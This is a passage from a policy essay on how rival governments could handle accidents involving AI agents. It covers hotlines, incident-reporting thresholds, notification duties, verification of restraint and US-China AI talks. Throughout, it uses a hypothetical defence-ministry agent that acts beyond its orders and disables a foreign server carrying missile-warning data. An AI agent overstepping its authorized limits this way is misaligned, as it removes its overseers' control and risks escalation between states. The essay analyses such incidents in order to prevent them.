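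The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet warships were nearby, and their crews might have thought the United States was joining the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the aircraft were doing. The message came early, and the Soviet fleet could check it by watching where the aircraft went.

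In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on three links for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical warnings, their existing nuclear risk reduction centres would pass on urgent questions around the clock, and senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin would have a secure telephone line. In October 2016, the United States used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. The link worked, but American officials called the reply noncommittal, and there was no misunderstanding for the link to clear up.

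Rival states sometimes fail to communicate in a crisis because one side doesn't answer. On 1 April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. The American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart because, Beijing said, the shooting had spoiled the atmosphere for talks. Two months later, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine daily calls.

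In the two Chinese cases, the trouble was political. An official may not dare to answer before the leadership has settled its position, and refusing to talk is also a form of protest. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis arrangements to seat belts that encourage reckless driving. A new hotline for AI incidents could go unanswered for the same reasons, unless both governments let their duty officers exchange facts without waiting for a political decision.

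### From ships to software agents

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed one another at sea and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for both navies' conduct but did not reduce their size. According to *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age* (Szarejko and Arquilla, 2021), ships had to use recognised signals when manoeuvring close together and warn surface vessels of submarines exercising nearby. The two sides reported accidents through their naval attachés and met every year to review how the agreement was working.

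The agreement lasted because both navies were losing time and equipment to collisions, and because naval officers could discuss the collisions without much publicity. Dangerous encounters still happened, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for drones and uncrewed ships that meet a rival's forces. They also suggested marking autonomous systems so that others could recognise them, keeping them out of agreed areas, sharing information about how states test them, and keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions.

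Szarejko and Arquilla apply the naval model to cyber accidents. States would declare which systems were off limits and report accidents privately and bilaterally through attachés. They point out two differences from the sea. Private companies own many of the networks involved, and dozens of states have serious cyber forces, so an agreement between two of them covers only part of the problem. A third difference is more damaging to the model. After a collision at sea, both crews usually know whose ship was involved and often who was at fault, but after a cyber accident the states involved may know neither who was responsible nor whether it was an accident.

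Marking could help with that third problem. An agent could carry a digital signature that only its owner could produce, and a victim that found the agent could ask the owner to confirm the signature. No government would sign agents it uses for spying, so marking would be practical only for agents that defend networks or pursue intruders. If the agent that disabled the telephone company's server had carried a signature, the rival would at least have known whom to contact.

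The main proposals would take effect at different points in that incident, in which the server also carried the rival's missile-warning data.

| Measure | When it could help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on cyber operations against nuclear systems | Before the agent acts | The owner may not know what the server carries |
| Signed agents | When the rival finds the agent | Spies will not sign their work |
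| Notice of an unauthorised act | When the owner learns of it | The owner may find out too late or stay silent |
| Shared reporting criteria | After a first assessment | The rules may exclude military incidents |
| Limits that a rival can check | Before the agent acts | Inspection would reveal secrets |

None of these measures would stop two automated defences from exchanging 15 replies in half an hour unless the verified limits included a ban on automatic retaliation.

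### A rule to leave nuclear systems alone

Acton sees two ways to reduce the danger in the short term. Each state could restrain its own riskiest cyber operations, or rivals could agree on norms. The most obvious norm would forbid cyber operations against nuclear forces and the systems that command them.

A state that agreed to stop attacking nuclear command systems might not lose much. Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" for a rival's nuclear command fanciful, because the rival could eventually find other ways to launch. At best, an attacker would get a "pause button". He also notes that the United States had explicitly raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems, so it had already announced part of its threshold for nuclear use.

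Espionage would be harder to give up. Access to a rival's military network may let a state follow the rival's forces around the clock, whereas a satellite in low orbit cannot watch one place continuously. If the ban covered only attacks, victims could still mistake spying for preparation for an attack. Extending the ban to spying would deprive each side of information that might reassure it in a crisis.

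The two sides would also have to decide what to do about dormant software they had already hidden in each other's networks. A state that found such software after the ban began might suspect that its rival had just broken the agreement.

States would also have to agree on what the rule covers. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even through several crises. But those lists cover power stations, research reactors and similar sites. A list of the servers and cables that carry missile warnings would be far more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to choose targets.

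Without such a list, the agent's owner could obey the ban in good faith and still cut a radar feed that the rival relies on for warning. The ban might even make the accident look worse, since the rival would see a broken promise as well as a lost feed. It would therefore need a procedure for admitting mistakes. Even so, the ban would give officials a reason to ask what a foreign server was connected to before letting an agent access it.

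### Would a state admit what its agent had done?

Rival states could model an agreement on one that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to report signs of interference with its missile-warning systems, and either could ask the other about an unexplained incident. A modern version could require a government to notify the other side when one of its AI agents had acted outside its orders.

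The notice might come too late. The rival's command post would lose its radar data within seconds, and the rival could move its missiles within hours, perhaps before the agent's owner knew that anything had gone wrong. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face breach, although a ministry supervising a single agent would probably be quicker.

A rival's right to ask about AI agents in its networks could therefore matter more than the owner's duty to report them. A question would prompt the owner to search its logs and halt its agents. The rival could ask whether any foreign agents were active in its telephone networks, rather than name the server and reveal that it was important.

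Timing also affects whether the rival believes the notice. A government that had attacked on purpose would rarely warn its victim before the attack was discovered, so early notice is better evidence of innocence than an excuse offered afterwards, which proves very little. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the rival starts with even odds that the attack was unintended, and that an innocent government would give early notice 30 per cent of the time and a guilty one 3 per cent. Early notice should then raise the rival's estimate of innocence from 50 to 91 per cent, while silence would lower it only to 42 per cent. Early notice would lose its value if guilty governments learned to send it whenever they expected to be caught.

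Even an innocent government that gives early notice admits to having been inside the rival's network, exposes its methods and loses its access. Szarejko and Arquilla warn that any agreement on cyber accidents depends on the offending state accepting responsibility, and that the target may not believe that state even then.

Let *C* be the cost of admitting the act, *D* the cost of being caught after staying silent, and *q* the chance of being caught. A government that considers only these costs will admit the act if:

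*C < q × D*

If being caught would do a government five times as much harm as admitting the act, it should admit the act when the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. Several companies whose systems AI agents entered during the 2026 tests had not noticed, which suggests that the chance of being caught is often low for a quiet intrusion. It is higher when a server goes down and somebody starts to investigate. Governments would therefore be least likely to report intrusions their rivals had not yet discovered, which are the ones where early notice would be most convincing.

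An agreement can make it less embarrassing for a state to admit a mistake by letting it report confidentially to an attaché and by promising not to punish prompt reports. Air accident investigators already work on a similar no-blame principle. A hostile government might still use the admission against the state that made it, particularly during a public dispute.

A state accused of a cyber intrusion can sometimes truthfully answer that a private person did it. In 2001 and 2002, Gary McKinnon, a British hacker looking for evidence of UFOs, broke into American military systems. About 2,000 military computers were offline for days, and Szarejko and Arquilla report alarm in the Pentagon over who was responsible. Britain was an ally, and there was no crisis. A rival that blamed a lone hacker, or a test agent that a company had lost control of, would need to offer much more than a denial.

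### Which accidents deserve a call?

A duty to report needs a threshold, or officials will argue about every incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether existing law excludes the incident. After that, some incidents, such as a developer losing control of its AI, go straight to other governments without proof of harm. The remaining criteria cover patterns across incidents, the kind and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

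When applied to ten incidents, the criteria called for international coordination in five, a lesser alert in two and no response in three. A state-sponsored cyberattack triggered the strongest response, but a case of military AI targeting triggered none because existing rules on AI incidents exclude military systems.

The case of the telephone company's server would be excluded in the same way. A defence ministry's agent had escaped its limits, which is a clear loss of control, but the military exclusion applies first, so nobody would consider that. Gomez and colleagues take the exclusion from existing law and don't defend it. Governments that want to prevent accidental wars would have to drop it, at least between themselves.

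Waiting for proof of harm would also miss the incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law on advanced AI uses thresholds such as more than 50 people killed or badly injured, or property losses above $1 billion. Replacing a telephone server might cost a few thousand dollars, far below the property threshold. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Rival states could draw up a similar short list of AI incidents to report, starting with any agent found operating without orders inside a foreign government's network and any agent found near nuclear systems.

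Another criterion groups incidents that share a cause, as European financial rules already do. If one faulty agent disabled 500 foreign machines, officials would assess the incidents together rather than dismiss each one as trivial.

The gap in reporting military accidents predates AI. In 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl disaster until two days after the explosion, by which time Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. A convention adopted that year requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

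A case from spring 2026 shows how a near miss can stay secret. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

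Nobody boarded the ship, so a rule based on harm would not have required a report. A near-miss rule might have, if it covered armed forces. But to comply, the United States would have had to tell China that it had nearly seized a Chinese ship based on a chatbot's output. It is hard to imagine any government volunteering that unless the other side had agreed to do the same.

### Promises that a rival can check

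A rival would be calmer if it knew in advance that an agent could not attack it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. That danger is much larger than a stray cyber agent, but a promise about either is similarly hard to make credible.

States could back their promises with costly signals or "foreclosure guarantees". One costly signal is "tying hands", in which a government ensures that breaking a promise would hurt it, for example by publicly staking its reputation on keeping it. A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making the promise difficult or impossible to break. A government could tie its hands by publicly pledging that its cyber agent will never retaliate automatically. Building the agent without any means of reaching foreign networks would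 come closer to a guarantee.

Patell and Guest identify two reasons to doubt a costly signal. The gains from breaking a promise may grow to outweigh the losses, which they call the power shift problem. The government's intentions may also change, which they call the type shift problem. A defence ministry might sincerely confine its AI agents to its own network in peacetime, then remove the limit when war seems likely or a new leader takes office. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy.

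One paper concludes that reassurance is very hard when a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible when the rival is uncertain. Cyber agents seem closer to the second case. A rival needs only enough confidence in a ministry's restraint to telephone before retaliating.

Checking the promise is the harder part. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see software, which takes seconds to copy or replace. If inspectors confirmed in the morning that an agent could not leave its owner's network, the owner could load a different version that afternoon. Inspectors with access to a machine could use a digital fingerprint to confirm that it was still running the approved software, but the fingerprint would not reveal another agent running in a different building.

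Inspection could also expose the secrets that make an agent useful. An offensive agent may rely on software flaws that its targets would fix as soon as they learned of them. Even a defensive agent's code would show a rival what the agent fails to detect. A government that is keeping its promise might therefore refuse inspection, and its rival could not tell whether it was cheating.

Szarejko and Arquilla conclude that agreements should cover behaviour rather than numbers of weapons. Under a ban on disabling foreign warning systems, a victim could detect many violations on its own network without seeing the attacker's software. It would still have to work out who was responsible, and a skilled intruder may leave no trace. States can also detect violations of behavioural rules only after the agent has acted, which may be too late if the violation is the accident both sides feared.

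### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement would not have covered the disabled server, because nobody had decided to use a nuclear weapon.

On 20 September 2026, two days after CNN reported the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. It would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out the dispute over American chip exports. Huxiu links the proposal to the ship incident because of the timing, but neither government has confirmed a connection.

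After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" and a regular dialogue. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text refers to "SI", for super intelligence, while the Chinese text refers to "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

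It might be unclear which of these two arrangements covers the server incident. It would be an AI incident because an agent exceeded its orders, and a military one because a defence ministry owned the agent. A duty officer could spend an hour finding out which line to use. It would be simpler to let either line accept any report and pass it on.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu identifies a deeper disagreement over who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. China wants reciprocal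 rules and does not want the United States alone to define a reportable incident.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what the talks needed to settle: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. These are sensible questions, and they suggest that the September announcement created little more than the intention to talk.

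Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the 2024 statement, but disabling a telephone server would hardly count as a major operation, and a single human approval at launch might satisfy it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi also called for human control at the meeting, while Trump opposed global regulation.

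On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Outside government, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese view of the steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. The unanswered calls of 2001 and 2023 support this advice.

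### Wider talks

Other states have mostly agreed on principles. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to the technology and asked for governments' views, but it created no procedure for handling an accident.

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

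A less publicised UN measure, a directory of diplomats and technical staff whom governments can contact about a cyber incident, may be more useful in an emergency. It opened in 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. If an AI agent passed through a server in a third country, that country's government could find out whom to call in the other governments involved, although the directory does not oblige anyone to answer.
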